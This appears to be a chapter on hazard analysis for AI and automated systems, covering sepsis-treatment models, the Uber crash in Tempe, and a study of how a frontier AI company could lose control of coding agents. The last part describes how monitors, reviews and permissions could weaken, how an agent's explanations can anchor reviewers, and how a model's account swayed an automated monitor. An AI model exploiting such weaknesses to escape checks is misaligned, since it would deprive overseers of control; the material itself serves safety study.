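The scenarios can also miss hazards that nobody thought to define. The fluid order for the woman in Henderson would have passed all four. Because her blood pressure was low, doing nothing would count as hazardous under the first scenario, but giving a large volume of fluid would not. The last scenario, on excess fluid, covers only patients with normal blood pressure. None of the four mentions dialysis or kidney failure. The AI Clinician was built for intensive care, not emergency rooms, and Festor and colleagues (2022) say a finished system should also consider hazards such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. But passing all four scenarios would not show whether the AI's advice was safe for a patient like the woman in Henderson.

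### A hazard between two doses

Researchers can search for missing scenarios more systematically by examining the work around the model. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) did this in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* for an earlier reinforcement learning model. That model recommends the same two treatments but appears to be separate from the AI Clinician.

They first drew a workflow in which a doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation and then makes a final decision, which a nurse carries out. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through it using SHARD, a method that resembles FMEA but prompts the team with a fixed set of words: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For vasopressors, they identified six hazards, such as giving the drug late or giving the wrong drug.

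The word "Incorrect" led the team to a hazard that involves two doses instead of one, a sharp change from the first to the second. Vasopressors act within minutes, so clinicians usually change the dose gradually. A sudden drop can cause a collapse in blood pressure, and a sudden rise can cause a stroke or an irregular heartbeat. The team listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube and a doctor accepting a sharp change because the model recommended it.

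They then tested the model for this hazard by counting the patients whose recommended dose jumped by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next.

| Source of the doses | Patients with a sudden large change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

To get the modified model, Jia and colleagues gave it the change from the previous dose as an input and added a penalty during training:

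penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

Changes of up to 0.75 carry no penalty, and above that the penalty grows with the size of the change. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the model's other objectives.

The original model had done what its training rewarded, and each dose could have looked reasonable alone, so a tester who scored doses one at a time would have missed the jumps between them. In this case, the hazard analysis identified what to check, and a test of the model then checked it. Using the two methods together in this way is better than treating them as rivals.

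The team required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice". They judged that the modified model met this requirement, but its 8% rate is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Nobody has shown that patients would do better with the modified model, since the study used past records, not a clinical trial.

### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

Jia's workflow relies on a doctor to catch whatever dangerous advice remains. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested that safeguard with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward in London (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). The ward had a mannequin patient, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

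Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each one, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

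Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The study's summary gives the figure as 92%, but that includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the treatment, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have stopped it. Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their caution was not specific to unsafe advice.

Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation and in 57% after they saw an unsafe one. The safeguard therefore depends partly on a senior colleague, and a hospital that has none available at night should expect a result nearer 83% than 92%.

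In one unsafe case for each doctor, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors (5%), both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it. But the pressure came from a scripted nurse with less authority than they had, whereas Hart was under pressure from the nurse in charge.

The screen also showed four explanations for each recommendation, including the patient data that had influenced it most and its predicted effect on the risk of death. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors paid more attention to the screen when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations about as often whether the advice was safe or unsafe, although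 the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and those who rated them highly did not look at them more.

The experiment could not measure whether the explanations helped doctors stop more unsafe recommendations, because every doctor saw all four explanations at once and no group worked without them. It does suggest that a hospital should not count an explanation as a safeguard just because doctors say they like it.

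The stopping rate would probably be lower on a real ward. The doctors in the study had no time pressure, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and Festor and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that choosing extreme doses could have raised the rate.

### Multiplying human and AI miss rates

A person and an AI that both make mistakes can still be safer together than either is alone. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this to argue against judging an AI's safety only by its own accuracy. In one example, about hazards in scientific laboratories, a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. The share that both miss is then

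0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06,

so the pair catches 94%.

The argument against testing the AI alone is sound, but the 6% holds only if the misses are independent, meaning that the researcher is no more likely to miss a hazard when the AI has missed it too. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

0.06 + *r* × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.06 + 0.18*r*.

A moderate correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the figure, to 11.5%. At worst it reaches 20%, when the AI misses everything the researcher misses.

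Misses can be correlated simply because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that half the hazards are easy and half are hard. The person misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the AI misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. Even if their misses are independent within each half, the share that both miss is

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.09,

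or half as much again as the simple product. Sepsis may well behave like this, since Wong and colleagues cite evidence that sepsis which begins in hospital is both more complex clinically and harder to predict than sepsis which patients already have when they arrive.

False reassurance, which is also a risk with the emergency-call alerts, can increase the correlation. If it led people to miss two-thirds of the hazards that the AI misses, the share missed by both would be 0.30 × 0.67 ≈ 0.20, and the AI would bring no benefit. Even this result assumes that people act on every correct warning, which the Copenhagen dispatchers did not do.

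Radpour recognises much of this. The paper calls correlated errors the most dangerous case and recommends tests that measure them. But it also states that an advisory AI's errors are "largely uncorrelated" with human lapses of attention, and it gives no measurement of this for the laboratory example. Its results table does not account for correlation.

The calculation also leaves out harm that the AI introduces. In a hospital, a false alert can start unnecessary treatment, so it can do more harm than the "operational friction" Radpour describes. That description may be fair in a laboratory, where a needless warning takes a minute to deal with. Even a harmless false alarm in a hospital takes staff away from other patients. A nurse in California told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, and that checking each one pulled nurses away from patients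 already known to be at high risk.

The important measure for harmful advice is the share that people fail to stop. In the London simulation this was 17%, measured directly without assuming independence. If 1% of a system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, about 0.17% of all recommendations would be unsafe and not stopped. A hospital would need its own figures for both, because the 1% is hypothetical and the 17% comes from obvious errors that doctors had time to consider.

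### Sepsis care in general practice

Analysts can study how people manage sepsis before any AI is introduced. McNab, Freestone and colleagues did this in *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management of possible sepsis* (2018), a study that did not concern AI. They used FRAM to examine how general practices in one Scottish health authority dealt with patients who might have sepsis, interviewing people involved in the work and reviewing the records of patients sent to hospital. Their model had 14 functions, and the output of every function varied. A group of experts then used the model to design improvements that would fit the way staff already worked.

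McNab's team did not make the comparison below. It relies on hindsight and applies ideas from Scottish general practice to American hospitals. It uses ordinary activities in sepsis care rather than the published model's function names.

| Activity | What depends on it | Later problem it could have pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the patient | The choice of treatment | An alert prompts an order for fluids before the examination |
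| Passing on the patient's history | Treatment by staff who have never met the patient | Whoever orders the fluids does not know about the dialysis |
| Taking measurements and blood tests | The judgement that sepsis is likely | The model has no usable score before the blood count |
| Asking a colleague for advice | Decisions in doubtful cases | A nurse's objection reaches a doctor only by chance |

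The examination is the most useful of these. In FRAM terms, the alert is an input to giving fluids, and the examination should be a precondition. If the alert can start the fluids without the examination, an analyst could see the missing precondition in the diagram without knowing how the model works.

Hindsight makes the match look better than it is. Fourteen functions allow 14 × 13 = 182 one-way links between pairs, and when every function varies, an analyst who knows the outcome can nearly always find a link that fits it. In a fair test, analysts would write down their predictions before the hospital switched on the alerts.

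A FRAM model of general practice also could not have shown that Epic's first model barely distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, or that a treatment model changed doses too sharply. Finding these problems required running the two models on patient records.

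## Automated driving

In sepsis care, each research team had to decide for itself how to look for hazards in software that was working as built. Engineers who develop automated cars have a published standard for this, ISO 21448. It covers hazards that remain when nothing has a fault, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot make out a dark coat at night. The industry's other main safety standard for vehicle electronics, the older ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults, such as a short circuit that stops the brakes from responding.

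### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that either the specification leaves out something the vehicle needs to do or a component does not perform well enough. Neither requires a component to fail in the narrow sense.

The standard covers driver assistance as well as full automation. It includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Koelln (2023), a dissertation on hazard analysis for autonomous vehicles, argues that the analyses in ISO 26262 are no longer enough on their own.

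Engineers following ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They first describe what the function should do and how its behaviour could cause harm, for instance by braking hard for no reason. They then look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that cause an insufficiency in the function to produce hazardous behaviour. Low sun might be a triggering condition for a camera that performs poorly in glare. They improve the function or restrict where it may operate, and test it in the known hazardous scenarios.

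Engineers cannwrite tests for unknown hazardous scenarios, so they search for them by driving long distances on public roads, varying conditions at random in simulation, and combining conditions that they had previously tested separately. They can never show that they have found them all. The later steps in the standard, as ISO lists them, are therefore to evaluate the remaining risk, decide whether to release the function, and keep watching for problems once it is in use.

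The 2022 edition, the first full one, is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision. ISO published the earlier version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), ten months after an automated car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The vehicle operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

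| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and the system's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
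| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

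The sensors detected the woman in good time, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The problem was how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's past positions with a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each with no history of moving towards the car's lane. The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

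A test of the classifier alone would have counted the wrong labels but not shown why they mattered so much. "Bicycle" is a fairly good label for a person pushing a bicycle. If the software had kept the pedestrian's past positions, it might have predicted her path even as the labels changed. Uber changed the software after the crash to keep them.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. They therefore limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and limited how fast the deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision needed more than that, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent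 a collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

The one-second delay looks like the obvious culprit, but removing it alone would have changed little. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed

7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds

to reach the permitted maximum, and the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the full braking that police measured on that road, 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, the car could have stopped from 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) in about

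19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres.

The car had about 22 metres left. The delay, the gradual build-up of braking and the late prediction each made the others worse. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

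That simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had a commercial interest in the result. The factory system's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track, using a dummy with a bicycle. By December 2018, Uber had also resolved the technical obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority.

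### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. NTSB investigators found that the operator had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The operator last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

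Uber banned phone use and told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee rode in the passenger seat to record events. Uber then gave the operator a tablet for that job and removed the second person, which let it run more cars but made both rules harder to enforce. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

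| Event or condition | Did it depart from a specification or rule? | Nearest category in ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watched a show | Yes | Foreseeable misuse, or abuse |
| The pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk | Yes, from Arizona law | Triggering condition |
| The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Only if Uber had set a level of accuracy that it missed | Insufficient performance |
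| The software discarded past positions and did not expect jaywalking | No | Insufficient specification |
| The system delayed braking and did not brake hard to soften the impact | No | Insufficient specification |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | No | Insufficient specification |
| One operator did the work of two | No | Operating procedure, not a vehicle function |
| Managers rarely reviewed the recordings | Unclear, since nobody documented how often they should | Operating procedure |

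The last column is a retrospective exercise. The standard did not yet exist, and it is written for series-production vehicles.

Tempe is therefore not a pure case of harm without component failure. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and the operator had broken the rules. But most of the design choices in the table reduced the chance that anything else would make up for that inattention. The braking delay and the decision to switch off Volvo's system both relied on an alert operator. Uber then removed the colleague who might have noticed the operator using a phone.

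Whether ISO 21448 would cover the operator's behaviour depends on how one reads its exclusion of deliberate violations. Watching television was deliberate but also foreseeable, because Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the preceding year. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and cited research showing that people become worse at noticing automation's failures as those failures become rarer. For safety purposes, the better reading is that a developer should plan for such behaviour, because excluding every deliberate act would leave out much of what bored people do when a machine seems to be working well.

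Jaywalking was also a known scenario. Operators told investigators that they met it routinely, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. The training matched what operators met on the road, but the software was designed on the assumption that pedestrians would use crosswalks. An analyst could have found this gap in an afternoon by comparing the training course with the software's list of pedestrian goals.

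### A FRAM model of overtaking

A group at the Technical University of Munich has used FRAM to study how automation might change ordinary driving, before any crash. Niklas Grabbe and colleagues began with a case study, *Safety of automated driving* (2020). *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) followed with a much larger model of a car overtaking a slower one on a straight rural road, with a third car behind and traffic approaching. In one version a person drives the overtaking car, and in the other an automated system that needs no human supervision drives it. People drive all the other cars in both versions.

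The model has 285 functions and 799 couplings. The researchers based the first version on a published task analysis of driving, then added what they learned from ten people who drove the scenario in a simulator and explained their actions. Seven human factors experts reviewed the result. The researchers estimated how much each function varies by observing 30 more drivers in the simulator and interviewing another 30 people about their driving. They had no driving data for the automated system, so they asked 12 automation experts.

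They then turned the variability into numbers. An output scores 1 if it is on time, 2 if too early, 4 if too late and 5 if it never comes. It scores 1 if precise, 3 if acceptable and 5 if imprecise. Suppose that a driver performs a function on time in 90% of cases and too late in 10%, and precisely in 20% and acceptably in 80%. The score is

(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) = 1.3 × 2.6 ≈ 3.4.

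The researchers doubled such scores where a coupling would amplify the variation, halved them where it would damp the variation, and weighted them by how central each function was to the network. Like the risk priority number, this method multiplies ranks as if they were measured quantities. The researchers also chose the weights by judgement and acknowledge that nobody has validated them.

The automated system had the higher total, and the gap was largest while it was following the slower car and deciding whether to overtake. Its riskiest functions were mostly perception and judgement, above all observing oncoming traffic. For human drivers, the riskiest were mostly actions such as keeping a safe distance, and none was a perception function. Grabbe and colleagues concluded that people and automation should share the manoeuvre, with people deciding whether to overtake and automation handling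 most of the return to the lane.

The comparison is weaker than the model's size suggests. Only six experts rated each automated function, and each expert picked only the most likely outcome, while the interviewed drivers estimated how often each outcome occurred. The ratings also reflect how experts saw automation in 2021, so they don't show how current systems perform.

The drivers may have overrated themselves too. The simulator could not capture most perception and judgement, so those scores came largely from drivers' accounts of their own driving. Accident statistics give some reason to doubt the scores. Overtaking when the traffic situation was unclear was the second most common cause of fatal overtaking accidents on German rural roads, at 19%, yet the model did not rate the matching functions as high risks for human drivers. It did rate judging whether it was safe to overtake and merging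 back into the lane as high risks, and these correspond to the first and third most common causes.

A more important limitation for finding new hazards is that Grabbe and colleagues used the same functions and couplings for the human driver and the automated system, and changed only how much each function varied. This made the two comparable, but it excluded hazards from work that automation creates, such as supervising a car that almost never needs help, as the operator in Tempe did. The researchers accept that sharing control would add functions and could cause complacency and confusion, so their recommended division of labour would need its own analysis.

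### Whether the model predicted anything

*Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler, 2022) is one of the few studies that test a FRAM model against new behaviour. Forty people, half of them under time pressure, each drove the overtaking scenario nine times in a simulator. In some runs the car ahead braked abruptly and weaved. In others the oncoming cars drove at 120 km/h instead of 100, which shortened a ten-second gap to 8.3 seconds. The researchers also replaced the lead car with a truck, or added fog and rain.

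If the model was right, each disturbance should have changed the functions directly coupled to it but not uncoupled ones. A predicted change counted as a hit if it occurred and a false alarm if it did not. An unpredicted change counted as a miss.

The model's predictive validity was "limited", and the researchers found that the model could not be applied to other conditions without adaptation. They suggest using such tests to calibrate a model rather than validate it. Grabbe (2023) later gave as a reason that interacting functions are hard to test empirically and that a FRAM model makes no single, absolute prediction that could prove wrong.

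This modest result covers only a small part of the model. The researchers disturbed two of its 210 main functions, and people drove the overtaking car every time, so the predictions about automation remain untested. Most hazard analyses are tested even less, and publishing a disappointing result makes the group's work more credible.

### What each method could find

Grabbe and colleagues did not compare their model with an analysis under ISO 21448, so it is unknown which hazards FRAM found that such an analysis would have missed. FRAM most likely contributed by identifying links between road users. In the model of human driving, the function of keeping a safe distance from the car ahead has twelve outgoing couplings, nine of which lead to the driver behind.

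In a hypothetical case, an automated car keeps adjusting its distance while it waits to overtake. The driver behind gets impatient and moves closer. The automated car pulls out, but the gap in oncoming traffic is too short, and when it tries to drop back, the driver behind has filled its space. Its sensors may have worked perfectly throughout. Engineers who look for triggering conditions mainly in things that interfere with sensors, such as glare or fog, could miss this scenario, although the standard allows them to include it. Once they have identified it using FRAM, they can test it like any other scenario.

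Simulation can then show how often the scenario ends badly and which details matter. Volvo's simulation showed that its system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 cases out of 20, which neither a FRAM diagram nor a list of triggering conditions could have established. In Uber's simulation, the company's revised software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. But both companies were simulating a crash they already knew about. To simulate the same scenario before March 2018, somebody would have had to think of including a jaywalker and model how operators become inattentive after months of uneventful supervision.

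Fleet data can contain things that nobody thought of. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. That record says little about the risk of a death, because if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trips, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which here is

3 / 50,000, or one in about 17,000 trips.

The data would have been far more useful for studying events that happen often and do no harm. An engineer could have searched the logs for pedestrians away from crosswalks whose classification kept changing, or counted how often the system suppressed braking and checked whether the hazard was real. An engineer can do this without a theory of how the events might combine, but somebody has to decide that the events are worth counting.

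Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed the recordings of the operator before the crash, although the operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

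## AI coding agents inside a frontier AI company

Engineers at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, use *coding agents*. These AI systems take a task described in words, write the code and run commands to test it. Software monitors the agents' work, but people have time to examine only a small part of it in depth. Uber similarly recorded its vehicle operators but seldom watched the recordings.

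Carlucci and colleagues asked whether people at a frontier AI company could lose control of its coding agents even with reasonable safeguards in place. They modelled a generic company, using documents published by real ones, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The modelled company restricts what its agents can reach, monitors them, has people review code before it enters the shared codebase, and investigates incidents. The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The danger is greater at an AI company than at most others because its agents may be able to change the systems that train and test later models.

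### Why they set FMEA aside

The researchers wanted methods designed for hazards that arise from interactions between components. They describe FMEA as a catalogue of the ways individual components fail, which makes it less suited to these hazards. They rejected fault trees and bow-tie diagrams partly because these assume an identifiable triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may not have one. They also rejected numerical risk models because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a rate.

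Carlucci's group describes FMEA too narrowly, since the radiotherapy centres used it to rank poor human review as well as software faults. The group's decision to use other methods is still reasonable, because separate rows in an FMEA would not show that review and monitoring might weaken at the same time and for the same reasons. But the group did not carry out an FMEA, so its results can't show what one would have missed.

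### Six functions and one decision

The FRAM model has six functions.

| Function | Who or what carries it out | What it supplies to other functions |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software using an agent | Developer | The task description, approvals during the work, and a change submitted for review |
| Generate and run code changes | AI agent | Code, an explanation of the code, and logs |
| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Accepted code, which the agent reads when it starts later tasks |
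| Monitor the agent's activity | Automated monitor and human analysts | A risk score |
| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing power, access to files and networks, and logging |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, managers and security staff | The agent's standing instructions, its permissions, review requirements and alert thresholds |

The researchers treated the last two as background, meaning that they assumed infrastructure and policies stay the same during a single coding task.

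In the third function, a reviewer decides whether to accept a change. The reviewer has the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review requirements and the monitor's risk score. These four inputs vary separately, and the reviewer must turn them into a single yes or no. No other function requires this, although some have as many links or more.

Each input can be acceptable without being very good. The developer may have only skimmed the code. The agent's explanation can be wrong without any intent to deceive. The review requirements may date from when agents wrote much less code. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their monitoring as happening after a session ends, so a reviewer can approve a change before the risk score exists, much as the radiologist could sign a report before the earlier scan had loaded.

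### Four ways that ordinary work could weaken the safeguards

To find hazards, Carlucci and colleagues asked what would happen if several functions were merely acceptable at the same time. They describe four patterns.

In the first, a company's staff collectively loosen its safeguards. They want to work quickly, are tired of false alarms, and have come to trust the agent. They grant exceptions to the permission rules, and the exceptions accumulate. They retire alert rules that have never caught a real problem. The review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows, so each change gets less attention. Each of these decisions can be sensible, but they all reduce the margin for error. Because this pattern develops over weeks and months, the researchers had to drop their assumption of stable policies to describe it.

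A hypothetical calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose that a faulty change can cause harm only if the developer, the reviewer and the monitor all miss it, and that each misses 10% of such changes independently. The share that all three miss is

0.1³ = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

If the same pressures raise each miss rate to 20%, the share becomes

0.2³ = 0.008, or eight in 1,000.

Each team's miss rate would double, while the company's risk would rise eightfold. Both figures would be higher if the three tended to miss the same faults, which is plausible when one AI model reviews another's code.

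In the second pattern, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly when the company replaces its model with a newer one. Staff set the alert thresholds and review procedures for the old model, and these may not suit the new one even if it is better in every respect that its developers tested. Hospitals using Epic's sepsis model had a related problem, since a threshold that suited one health system could be far off in another.

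In the third pattern, agent-written code gradually becomes the standard for judging later code. The agent reads the existing codebase before writing more, and reviewers and automated tests also use existing code as a guide to what is normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias can get into the tests that should catch it. This could happen quickly. If a company replaced 5% of its tests each month, chosen at random, and the agent wrote all the replacements, then after a year the agent would have written

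1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

of the tests.

In the fourth pattern, the agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Similarly, the AI contours may have anchored the oncologists who edited them.

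None of the four patterns requires a component to fail, though this can depend on the company's rules. For example, if its policy required staff to retest the monitor before every model change, skipping the retest would be a component failure.

### What the other two methods found

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way to check the description of a planned system for gaps. Analysts list who controls what and what feedback they get, then record anything the description leaves out. AI companies don't publish such a description in one place, so the researchers wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They modelled 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps.

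In four of the 21 relationships, the public documents name nobody to carry out the action. One of these actions is pausing or restricting a model after the company loses confidence in it. The documents name an executive who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but they don't say who would withdraw a model already in use. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the published structure gives someone the power to expand a model's use but gives nobody the power to reduce it. This slightly overstates the gap, because their own table has the same executive making decisions that can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. As the researchers acknowledge, a company may also have appointed someone to withdraw models without saying so publicly.

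In the STPA analysis, the controllers are the engineers, the safety and security team, and the agent itself. The researchers found 22 unsafe control actions for seven control actions. In one, the safety team orders the agent to stop, but only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the problem but needed time to get a decision, or the warning may have waited in a queue. The monitor, the team and the stop command could all have worked as specified.

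The three findings describe different problems. In the STECA finding, nobody is publicly responsible for acting. In the STPA finding, the right people act too late. In the FRAM patterns, people act on time, but their checks have become less effective.

Carlucci and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the methods complement each other, but some of the differences come from what they put in each diagram. Their seven STPA control actions do not include accepting a code change, which is the central decision in the FRAM model. If they had included it, "accepts the change before the risk score arrives" would have been an obvious case of a control action given too early. Their STPA scenarios also include a controller who trusts the agent too much because of its past performance, which overlaps with the first FRAM pattern. The three analyses produced different findings, but the study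 does not show that each finding required the method that produced it.

### Whether model evaluations would miss all of this

The researchers write that capability evaluations, alignment benchmarks and propensity tests would reveal none of their findings. This is true of the findings as stated, because testing the model alone cannot show who has the authority to withdraw it or how many exceptions have accumulated. But experiments could measure parts of the four patterns, and some would be close to ordinary model evaluations.

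| Pattern | What an experiment could measure | What would need records from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards loosen together | Little, because the change takes months | Whether exceptions, alert rules and time spent on review change in the same direction |
| A new model outdates the calibration | How well the existing monitor judges the new model's work | How long staff take to adjust the settings after each change of model |
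| Agent-written code becomes the standard | Whether errors build up when an agent works on its own code for many rounds | How much of the test suite the agent wrote |
| Explanations anchor reviewers | Whether reviewers find fewer bugs after reading an explanation | Whether the effect persists under a real workload |

Anchoring would be the easiest to study. A company could give reviewers code changes that contain known bugs and decide at random whether each reviewer sees the agent's explanation. Suppose that explanations reduce the share of bugs found from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

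2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.10² ≈ 388

reviews. Twenty reviewers in each group could supply these by examining 20 faulty changes each, though a real trial would need somewhat more because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other. The trial could also find that explanations help, since it is easier to spot a bug when you know what the code should do.

Such a trial tests people and a model together, so it is not a model evaluation in the sense used so far. Tests of software can show a similar effect. Anthropic ran an automated monitor on the record of a cybersecurity test that had gone wrong and found that the model's account of its situation had swayed the monitor's judgement. Anthropic called this concerning and is working to correct it. Carlucci and colleagues are right that standard model evaluations do not cover these hazards, but a developer could build tests for some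 of them once an analyst had identified them.

### What nobody has confirmed

FRAM depends on access to everyday work, but Carlucci's group had only a company's public documents, so its model shows work-as-imagined. Bos and colleagues, by contrast, compared a children's hospital's documents with what they saw in its clinics. Carlucci's group found its sources more informative than expected, but public documents cannot show whether reviewers really skim or whether exceptions really accumulate. The group says it has not confirmed any of the hazards in practice. It also declined to rank them, because ranking would require data on frequency and severity.

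The researchers also used a language model to help identify the couplings in the FRAM diagram and to suggest candidate patterns. For STPA, a model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate instance sorted them into a few dozen general types. The researchers checked this work, but they warn that AI assistance can skew which scenarios get considered and does not guarantee full coverage. Their fourth pattern could also apply to their own work, because someone who starts with a model's list may judge its items carefully without asking what is missing.

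The researchers dropped one pattern because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting these rejections makes the remaining four more credible. But the researchers judged the patterns by plausibility, and nobody has yet compared any of them with events inside a company.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

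This kind of observation became more feasible in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, supports this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that a company's working practices and safeguards, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, often matter as much to the risk as the model does. Carlucci and colleagues take a similar position.

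Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

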